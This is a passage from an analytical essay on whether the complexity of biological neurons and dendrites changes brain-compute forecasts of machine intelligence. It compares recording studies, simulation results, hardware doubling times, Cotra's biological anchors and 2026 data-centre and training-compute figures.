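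Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each simulated neuron consists of hundreds of compartments. The simulation ran on all of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and took up to 32 seconds for each second of brain activity. At full speed, Fugaku would perform 1.4 × 10^19 operations per simulated second, or about 1.6 × 10^12 per neuron. The true number is probably much lower, because such programs rarely use a computer's full speed, but it is still compatible with the range of 10^10 to 10^13 estimated earlier for compartmental models.

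Arkhipov also said that a simulation of a monkey brain with six billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. At the same speed per neuron, simulating one second would take more than five hours.

The team showed that such a simulation can run. Neither institution's announcement includes a comparison with recordings from a living mouse, and Arkhipov warned that building the model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The simulation shows a cortex at rest, without plasticity or neuromodulators and with only crude sensory input. He said that improving these parts would take much more data than anyone has.

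The simulation also leaves out some features that critics of point neurons consider important. The website of Neulite, the program that ran it, describes its neurons as "perisomatic" models. In the Allen Institute's cell models, that term normally means that only the area around the cell body has voltage-gated channels and the dendrites are passive. If the term has that meaning here, the simulated dendrites cannot produce sodium or calcium spikes, despite their hundreds of compartments. The fly model uses perhaps a hundred-millionth as much computing per neuron, but many of its predictions have been confirmed.

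### Predicting a neuron from its neighbours

For the mammalian cortex and hippocampus, the best evidence in favour of simple neurons comes from recordings rather than simulations. In *Nature Physics* in 2026, the physicist Christopher Lynn analysed how well one neuron's activity can be predicted from that of others recorded at the same moment. His method divides time into short bins and notes whether each neuron is active in each bin. It then builds the least structured model that reproduces two things: how often the neuron is active, and how often it is active together with each of the others. This model, a maximum-entropy model, turns out to be a point neuron:

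P(active) = σ(b + Σ w_i x_i)

Here x_i is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 otherwise, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Each input has its own direct effect, and no term depends on a combination of inputs.

Lynn measured success by how much of the entropy, the average uncertainty about whether a neuron is active, the model explained. According to *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026), direct effects from relatively few neurons explained more than 90 percent of the entropy in recordings from mice and 62 percent in *C. elegans*. In the mouse hippocampus, the model also predicted how often a neuron is active together with particular pairs or triplets of other neurons, and more than 99.8 percent of these predictions were within experimental error.

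The inputs in this analysis are the neurons the experimenters happened to record, and many of them may have no synapse on the neuron being predicted. A weight therefore measures how useful one neuron is for predicting another, not the strength of a connection between them. Any activity the model fails to explain could come from combinations of inputs, delays, unrecorded neurons or noise.

### The same neuron at three levels of detail

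Dehghani argues that a recording can make a neuron look simple by discarding the details on which its computation depends. In his example, a neuron has six inputs, three on each of two branches. Each input is on half the time, independently of the rest. A branch contributes only if all three of its inputs are on, a crude version of an NMDA spike:

P(fires) = 0.06 + 0.40 × (x1·x2·x3 + x4·x5·x6)

The neuron therefore has a 6 percent chance of firing if neither branch is complete, 46 percent if one is, and 86 percent if both are.

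Together, the six inputs provide 0.157 bits of information about whether the neuron fires. The best model with only direct effects captures 55.0 percent of this, because each input is informative by itself. A branch containing that input can be complete only if the input is on. The remaining 45 percent depends on which inputs are on together.

Now suppose the observer sees only a count of active inputs for each branch, capped at two, so that two and three active inputs look the same. Only one of the four combinations that give a count of two completes the branch, so the observer sees an average over all four. If one branch has a count of two and the other has less, the neuron fires 0.06 + 0.40 × 1/4 = 16 percent of the time. If both have a count of two, it fires 26 percent of the time. The large jumps to 46 and 86 percent disappear, and adding one effect per branch describes almost everything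 that remains.

Finally, the observer sees only the average of the two counts. An average of 1 may mean two on either branch and zero on the other, or one on each. The direct model must now capture all the available information, because a single variable has nothing to interact with.

| What the observer sees | Information available (bits) | Direct share of that information | Direct share of the neuron's total entropy |
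|---|---|---|---|
| All six inputs | 0.157 | 55.0% | 13.6% |
| One count per branch | 0.029 | 96.1% | 4.3% |
| Average of the two counts | 0.024 | 100% | 3.7% |

The neuron follows the same rule in every row. Its apparent simplicity increases only because the observer loses 85 percent of the information.

However, Lynn's 90 percent belongs in the last column, not the third. In the example, the last column's figure falls as detail is lost and never exceeds 14 percent, so this kind of lost detail cannot explain why the direct model did so well in mice. Dehghani acknowledges that Lynn reported the share of total entropy, and says the example is not meant as a model of those recordings.

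He also works out that if a model explains more than 90 percent of total entropy, no additional variable, including the voltage in a dendrite, can improve the prediction by more than the remaining tenth. This holds for the same output, in the same time bins, under the same conditions. It concedes a lot to those who think simple neurons are enough for forecasting machine intelligence, because they need the output to be right, however the cell produces it. For the worm, the limit is much weaker, at 38 percent.

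### Combinations that seldom occur

A direct model can also predict well in other ways without revealing what a neuron does. Safaai and Sabatini (2026) give a simple example in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*. Suppose a neuron responds only when inputs 1 and 2 are both active, and the experimenters also recorded a third neuron that is active exactly then. A direct model can give the third neuron a large weight and ignore inputs 1 and 2. It will predict perfectly whether the modeled neuron combines inputs 1 and 2 in its own dendrites or simply copies the third neuron.

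A second problem arises when some combinations of inputs are rare. Exclusive-or and ordinary "or" differ only when both inputs are on. Safaai and Sabatini simulated a neuron that combined the inputs in each of four pairs by exclusive-or. When both inputs of a pair were on only 0.5 percent of the time, a direct model captured 91 percent of the available information. When all combinations were equally common, it captured almost none.

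To look for this in real data, they used the same hippocampal recording of 1,485 neurons that Lynn had used. They chose 776 groups, each with one output neuron and three inputs, and measured how often the output was active for each of the eight input combinations. They could then keep these responses fixed and recalculate how well the direct model would do if the combinations had occurred with different frequencies.

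| Frequencies of the eight combinations | Median share of available information captured by the direct model |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 75% |
| As if the inputs were independent | 68% |
| All equally common | 46% |

The direct model captured at least half of the information in 674 groups when combinations were weighted by their recorded frequencies, but it fell below half in 324 of these (48 percent) when all combinations were weighted equally. Chance does not explain the drop, because none of 13,480 simulated groups with purely direct effects fell below half in the same way. In the visual cortex, where shorter recordings allowed only two inputs at a time, the drop was smaller, from 60 to 51 percent while mice viewed natural images and from 65 to 58 percent without them.

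Safaai and Sabatini deliberately chose groups in which the problem was likely to be severe, so the 48 percent is not an estimate for the whole hippocampus. When they chose groups without regard to the output neuron, the figure was even higher, at 74 percent, but it too covered only groups where the direct model had first succeeded.

Making all combinations equally common is also an extreme test. It gives each one a weight of 12.5 percent, while the rarest combination in a typical group occurred in 0.3 percent of time bins. A simple model that gets such rare combinations wrong may still be good enough for most of what an animal does, but it would fail if those combinations are the important ones, for instance when an animal meets something new. The hippocampal place cells described earlier are consistent with this concern, since their dendrites and cell bodies diverged when the surroundings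 changed.

### When good predictions justify leaving out detail

Safaai and Sabatini's results suggest that we should trust a simple model more if it still predicts correctly after an experimenter changes the conditions. Shiu and colleagues tested this in the fly by switching individual neuron types on and off, producing activity patterns that a fly would rarely or never produce itself, and the model was still right most of the time. Lynn analyzed only neurons' usual activity. For the cells they cover, the fly results are therefore stronger evidence that simple neurons are adequate, even though the percentages are no higher than Lynn's.

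Lynn's model also solves an easier problem than a simulation does, because it predicts one neuron from the real activity of the others at the same moment. In a simulation, every neuron's input comes from other simulated neurons, so errors feed back into the network. The unexplained tenth of each neuron's entropy might average out across thousands of neurons, or it might grow until the network behaves nothing like a brain. Recordings can't show which would happen, so the network has to be run. The fly models passed that test for a few short pathways.

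Dehghani accepts that the fly models' success supports describing those circuits at the level of whole cells, but points out that the models do not reveal each cell's internal organisation. By Carlsmith's test, that organisation matters to a forecaster only if it affects how the cell learns or changes its output in a situation the tests missed. The recordings and the fly simulations offer almost no evidence about learning, because they describe what neurons do with their existing synapses.

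He proposes a more direct test for cortex. Experimenters would measure how much finer variables, such as the voltage in each dendritic branch, improve predictions of the same output. They would then inhibit single branches or rearrange their inputs to see whether the simple description still works. Experimenters can already silence apical dendrites with light while a mouse makes decisions. A point-neuron model fitted before the silencing would have to predict how the cell responds afterward.

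## How far the objection moves forecasts based on the brain's computing power

Until someone runs such tests in cortex, forecasters have to allow that neuron-count estimates may be too low by a large factor. Correcting such an error would make the forecast date later by less than one might expect, because computing power has been growing exponentially.

### From a factor to a number of years

In a compute-equivalence forecast, which dates machine intelligence by when hardware matches the brain, the wait is T × log2(B ÷ S), where B is the brain estimate, S the speed of present machines and T their doubling time. If the brain really needs k times as much, the wait becomes

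T × log2(kB ÷ S) = T × log2(B ÷ S) + T × log2(k)

The date therefore slips by T × log2(k), whatever the original estimate was.

The value of T depends on which machine the forecast is about. Kurzweil and Moravec cared about price. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that AI chips' performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent range, 1.4 to 2.3). Nvidia's GB300 chip gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is 5.2 doublings in roughly nine years, or about the same rate.

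T has been closer to one year for the single largest machine. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997, Bostrom's starting point, performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis can perform 2.2 × 10^21, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That is 30 doublings in under 29 years. The newer operations are less precise, but counting each old 64-bit operation as eight 8-bit ones still gives about one doubling a year.

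| Error in the brain estimate (k) | Doublings | Delay in years, T = 1 | Delay in years, T = 1.7 | Delay in years, T from 1.4 to 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 | 6 | 5 to 8 |
| 10^3 | 10 | 10 | 17 | 14 to 23 |
| 10^6 | 20 | 20 | 34 | 28 to 46 |

A factor of ten hardly matters to a forecast that spans decades, but a factor of a million moves it by a generation.

The table's main weakness is that it holds T constant. Price-performance was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as a new generation of chips arrived. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an older analysis, found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the graphics chips typically used in machine learning and 2.95 years for the top chips at any given time. At 2.95 years, a thousandfold error would shift the forecast by 29 years instead of 17.

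The recent trend in the largest data centres suggests a shorter delay. According to another Epoch AI analysis, the computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which would cut the delay for a thousandfold error to six years. But that is 3.3-fold growth a year, and computing power per dollar improves only 1.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of 2.2 has to come mostly from larger budgets. Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, and five more years of budget growth at that rate would raise the cost of the largest data centre to about $1.8 trillion. So T = 7 months is reasonable for a small k, but for a large k the delay should be closer to those in the price-based columns.

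### Kurzweil's thousandfold allowance

Dettmers criticised Kurzweil for leaving out what happens in dendrites. Kurzweil's 2005 book had in fact made an allowance for it. The *Singularity is Near Appendix* gives the calculation for simulating the important nonlinearities in every neuron and connection:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 calculations per second

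The last factor is the allowance. Without it the product is 10^16, his figure for reproducing the function of every brain region.

The allowance did not affect the appendix's growth analysis, which assumes 10^16. Kurzweil evidently thought that machine intelligence needed the functional figure and that the larger one was for a more faithful simulation. Had he used 10^19, the hardware dates would have been ten doublings later. Those doublings would take fewer years in his model than in the table above, because he expected the growth rate to increase. For example, if computing power doubles in the first year and the growth rate then rises by 5 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes about eight years instead of ten.

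At measured prices, the allowance for complexity delays the forecast by longer, about 17 years. Epoch AI's figures imply that $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second. If that number doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations per second around 2035 and 10^19 around 2052.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity itself, the mid-2040s, depends much less on the complexity of neurons than this suggests, because the threshold he used to set it is arbitrary. He placed the singularity when the hardware produced in a year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, finds it unclear why anything particular should happen at that level, and why the developments he predicted for the early 2030s would not already be transformative. If each brain needed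 10^19 calculations per second instead of 10^16, the same hardware would be a million times more powerful instead of a billion, and nobody has given a reason why a million would be too little.

### How much detail, and how sure

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the widest range of estimates in their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation*. They estimated the computing power needed to copy a particular brain in software at successively finer levels of detail. The last column below shows how many years earlier or later each level would be reached than the level of spiking neurons, using T = 1.7.

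| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s | Years from the spiking-neuron level |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 17 earlier |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 0 |
| Electrical activity in the compartments of each cell | 10^22 | 23 later |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 40 later |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 45 later |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 51 later |
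| Where the complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 68 later |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 141 later |

Most participants in the workshop behind the report expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and small molecules. Even that narrower range runs from 10^18 to 10^25, a difference of 40 years at the price-based doubling time. The objection from complexity can therefore easily dominate a forecast of brain emulation.

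Carlsmith (2020) instead asked how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, he explains that his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires. The upper per-neuron figure is enough for a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

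Carlsmith also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on modelling neurons. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. This is surely too low, since the visual cortex does much more than sort pictures into a thousand categories, and networks of that time made mistakes that people do not. But even a thousandfold correction would raise the estimate only to 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith takes the visual estimates as weak evidence that his main range is not much too low. Deep networks that predict the output of retinal cells give higher estimates for the whole brain, between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s, though he doubts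 that all their arithmetic is necessary.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and put less than 10 percent on needing more than 10^21. A forecaster who starts from 10^15 and accepts his judgement would expect a median delay of zero, with a less than 10 percent chance of a delay of more than 20 years at T = 1, or 34 years at T = 1.7.

These are one careful outsider's opinions rather than measurements. Carlsmith's background is in philosophy, he says neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him were more sympathetic than average to low figures. Part of his preference for low figures may also come from the difficulty of proving a high one. Building a working model proves that the amount of computing it uses is enough, but proving that the brain's tasks require some larger amount would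 mean ruling out every method that uses less.

### Doing the job without the neuron

The main reply to the complexity objection is that a forecast of machine intelligence needs a task-sufficient model, one that can do what the brain does, not a copy of the brain. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has defended a strong version of this reply. In a January 2023 post, he supposed that someone knows how to build a human-level AI and has spent a few years making it efficient, then asked what hardware it would need. He estimated a 75 percent chance that it could run on a single high-end gaming computer of the time, with a graphics chip that performs roughly 10^14 FLOP/s.

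Byrnes argues that if the brain runs some algorithm for learning, predicting and planning, a programmer who knew that algorithm could write it using whatever operations suit a chip. The program wouldn't need to imitate a neuron's membrane, because the membrane is only the brain's way of carrying out a step of the algorithm.

In a discussion of the post, he illustrated this with an imaginary neuron whose synapses form 100 clusters of ten. A cluster produces a dendritic spike only if all ten of its synapses are active, and any dendritic spike makes the cell fire. The standard artificial unit would multiply 1,000 inputs by their weights, add the results, and compare the total with a threshold. A program can instead check all ten synapses in a cluster with one comparison, so it needs at most 100 comparisons. The standard unit would also get some cases wrong. The cell should fire when all ten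 synapses in one cluster are active, but not when nine are active in every cluster, 900 altogether, and no threshold on an equally weighted total separates these cases. So although the dendrites are essential to what this cell does, a program that models them does less arithmetic than the standard unit.

Simulating a computer's components can take far more computation than the computer itself performs. The 6502, the chip on which Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods, has about 3,500 transistors, and early versions ran at a million cycles per second. Updating every transistor twice per cycle takes 7 × 10^9 updates per second, but the chip completes only a few hundred thousand instructions per second. An investigator who knew nothing about its design and counted transistor updates would overestimate its computing power more than ten thousandfold. Carlsmith lists this kind of overestimate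 among his reasons to think the brain might need less than 10^13 FLOP/s.

However, the comparison is incomplete because the 6502's instructions are publicly available, while nobody knows the brain's algorithm. That algorithm may need a separate operation for most synaptic events, in which case knowing it would save little computation. A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a related problem with memory. Even if the same simple circuit repeats throughout the cortex, each copy has learned something different and needs its own weights, which he estimated would take 68 terabytes in total. A gaming computer's graphics card has less than a thousandth of that memory. Byrnes replied by asking how anyone could be sure of the 68 terabytes, when trained networks already handled language, speech and images with between 100 and 100,000 times less. His reply shows that 68 terabytes is not a known minimum,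 but it does not establish a lower one, because those networks could not then do everything a brain does.

### If evolution chose dendrites because they are efficient

A defender of complex neurons can answer that evolution does not maintain machinery that uses so many resources unless it is useful. Neurons take up space and use a lot of energy, and a cell that does the work of several simpler ones saves both. On this view, a designer who replaces pyramidal cells with simple units will need more of them to make up for the missing ability. One of Carlsmith's reasons to consider more than 10^17 FLOP/s is the expectation that biology is efficient and hard to imitate digitally.

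How far this objection delays a forecast depends on how many simple units it takes to replace one cell at a useful task. Imitating a layer 5 cell took a thousand units, which would mean a delay of 17 years at T = 1.7 if each unit needed as much computing power as a point neuron. But results on the tasks that researchers have trained model neurons to do suggest a smaller number. About eleven threshold units can compute the 10-bit parity that a detailed model cell learned, and in the comparisons by Jones and Kording, small ordinary networks usually matched or beat a branching tree with the same number of weights. Ten units per cell would mean a delay of six years.

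Efficiency also depends on which resources are scarce. Carlsmith points out that evolution had to work with slow, unreliable parts, a small genome and limited skull volume, and could not start again from scratch. A dendrite that replaces several cells saves the brain axons and the energy to drive them, but a program gains nothing from shortening an axon. Dendrites may therefore be an excellent solution for the brain and still be irrelevant to an engineer. Even so, the efficiency argument makes it less plausible that dendritic computation is just incidental biological detail, so a careful forecaster should leave some margin for it.

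### How an error can enter twice

A brain-sized model must be trained before it can be run, and training can take far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate the training requirement in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which she took to mean AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

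Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The simplest, the lifetime anchor, treats a person's upbringing as a training run. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. She thought an artificial system would need considerably more, and gave this anchor 5 percent of the weight. The largest, the evolution anchor, adds up the computing done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and comes to about 10^41 FLOP.

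Most of her weight, 65 percent, went to anchors based on how artificial neural networks learn. These start from the size of the model and work out the training as

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. H, the horizon, is the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether an action was good, and D is the number of such pieces of feedback the model needs in order to learn. Cotra took a central value of 10^16 for F, ten times the brain's rate, because engineered systems are often less efficient than natural ones, which in effect makes an allowance for the argument from evolution. D depends on the number of adjustable parameters, P, and Cotra assumed, based on the evidence at the time, that it grows as P^0.8.

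The brain estimate therefore enters twice. If the brain needs k times as much computing, F is k times as large. A larger model also has more parameters, and if P grows in step with F, then D grows by k^0.8. The training requirement rises by

k × k^0.8 = k^1.8

| Anchor | Effect of the error | Training compute multiplied by, for k = 10 | Training compute multiplied by, for k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
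| Lifetime | k | 10 | 1,000 |
| Genome (brain-sized model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes) | k | 10 | 1,000 |
| Neural network | k^1.8 | 63 | 250,000 |
| Evolution | At most k, if the error applies to small animals too | Up to 10 | Up to 1,000 |

For the neural-network anchors, a thousandfold error amounts to 18 doublings instead of 10, because training compute grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.8. This lengthens the delay from 10 to 18 years at one doubling per year, and from 17 to 30 years at 1.7 years per doubling. Later research at DeepMind found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which would raise the exponent to 2.

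The second effect depends on an assumption that the complexity of neurons calls into question. If dendrites add operations but hardly any trainable variables, F rises while P stays about the same, and the error enters the forecast only once. This is the case in the network that imitates a layer 5 cell, where the later layers stay fixed. If instead every synapse has ten independently trainable variables, P rises even though the computation needed to run the model may hardly change. A training forecast therefore depends more on how many trainable variables a neuron has than on how many operations it takes to simulate its electrical activity. None of the single-cell experiments has measured the number of trainable variables in a living neuron.

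### The brain estimates against the machines of 2026

One can now compare the estimates with real hardware. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, for a peak of 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, and projects 3.6 × 10^21 for early 2027. Cottier and Bye still called it the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Epoch AI ranks a site in New Carlisle ahead of it in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but that ranking is by electrical power.

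The table shows the capacity and cost of Colossus 2 divided by four estimates of the brain's computing power: Carlsmith's middle figure, the top of his main range, Kurzweil's estimate with the allowance for dendrites, and the 2 × 10^21 that results from running the seven-layer network for every neuron. A "lifetime" is 10^9 seconds.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brains it could run at once | Cost per brain | FLOP in a lifetime | Time to perform them |
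|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2.2 million | $16,000 | 10^24 | 8 minutes |
| 10^17 | 22,000 | $1.6 million | 10^26 | 13 hours |
| 10^19 | 220 | $160 million | 10^28 | 53 days |
| 2 × 10^21 | 1.1 | $33 billion | 2 × 10^30 | 29 years |

So at peak speed, one data centre matches even the highest estimate in the table. That estimate no longer justifies forecasting that the largest machine is decades away from matching the brain's computing power. It still makes an enormous difference to forecasts of price, because the hardware to match one brain costs as much as a used car in the first row and as much as the whole data centre in the last.

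These figures overstate what the hardware can do, for several reasons. Real programs reach only part of a chip's peak speed. The peak itself is half as high with 16-bit arithmetic as with 8-bit, which puts it below 2 × 10^21. Memory is also a limit, and Carlsmith stresses that his estimates assume enough of it. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who had to regenerate his simulated brain's anatomy at every step because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights. Colossus 2 has about 440,000 chips with some 200 to 300 gigabytes each, or roughly 100,000 terabytes in total. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a brain needs 59 to 590 terabytes, so Colossus 2 has enough memory for about 200 to 2,000 brains, far fewer than the 2.2 million in the first row.

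Colossus 2 draws 946 megawatts for its computers, and the brain draws about 20 watts. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 20 times as much computing per watt as the data centre. At the high estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, it does about 40 million times as much. That would not violate the laws of physics, because the brain need not work by digital arithmetic, but it would be a very large advantage for slow and noisy cells.

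Training runs give a second comparison. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. One reply points out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

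The ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times Cotra's lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP and equals the lifetime figure for a brain running at 10^17 FLOP/s. For a brain running at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the lifetime figure would be 20,000 times the ceiling. Cotra's neural-network anchors were also far above the ceiling, mostly at 10^30 FLOP or more.

This does not refute her anchors, which assumed the training methods of 2020 and were meant for transformative AI, not for any frontier model. She also expected better methods to reduce the requirement over time. But the result counts against treating the high brain estimates as a minimum for useful intelligence, because training models that advanced the frontier took less than one twenty-thousandth of the computation such a brain would perform in a lifetime.

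Running these models takes even less by comparison. According to an outsider's guess in the same LessWrong reply, one version of Claude Opus uses about 450 billion parameters at a time. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter in use for each token, a word or piece of a word. At 100 tokens per second, much faster than anyone speaks, that would be about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's middle figure. Producing text is only part of what a brain does, but so much ability at 10^14 FLOP/s would be surprising if intelligence in general required 10^21.

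### What a hardware threshold can and cannot date

Even if an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain was correct, it was no guide to the year in which capable programs would appear, because hardware was not the only thing missing. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody then knew how to make them hold a conversation. The software came later, through a combination of new training methods, large datasets and more computing power.

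The amount of computing needed for a given ability also changes over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of five to ten per year. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in requirements disappears in three to four years. The fall comes from cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition between suppliers, and it applies to abilities that models already have, so one cannot simply use it as T in the conversion formula. But it shows that the computing requirement can fall faster than hardware improves, and a forecast with a constant B leaves this out.

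McCandlish similarly argued, about regulation, that computing power tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders assumed, that many recent gains came from algorithms, and that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It finds drawbacks in these limits too, partly because the loss does not reflect what the model learns in later stages. If developers who know exactly how much computing went into their models cannot infer the models' abilities from it, forecasters can hardly use an estimate for the brain that is uncertain by several powers of ten to predict when AI will gain a particular ability.

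None of this much affects Allen and Greaves's argument about understanding the brain. Large trained models are strong evidence against one step, the need for a prior science of cognition, since their developers built them without waiting for neuroscientists to explain dendrites. The rest of the argument stands, because emulating a particular brain requires measurements of its synapses as well as computing power. A data centre that performs 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second cannot supply the measurements still missing for a worm, let alone those for a human cortex.

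The complexity of neurons could still affect a forecast of machine intelligence through its role in learning. A person learns to speak from a few years of conversation, while language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If the machinery inside synapses and dendrites lets people learn from so little data, a machine without it would need more data to learn, rather than more FLOP/s to run. Converting a factor in FLOP/s to a number of years would not capture that difference.
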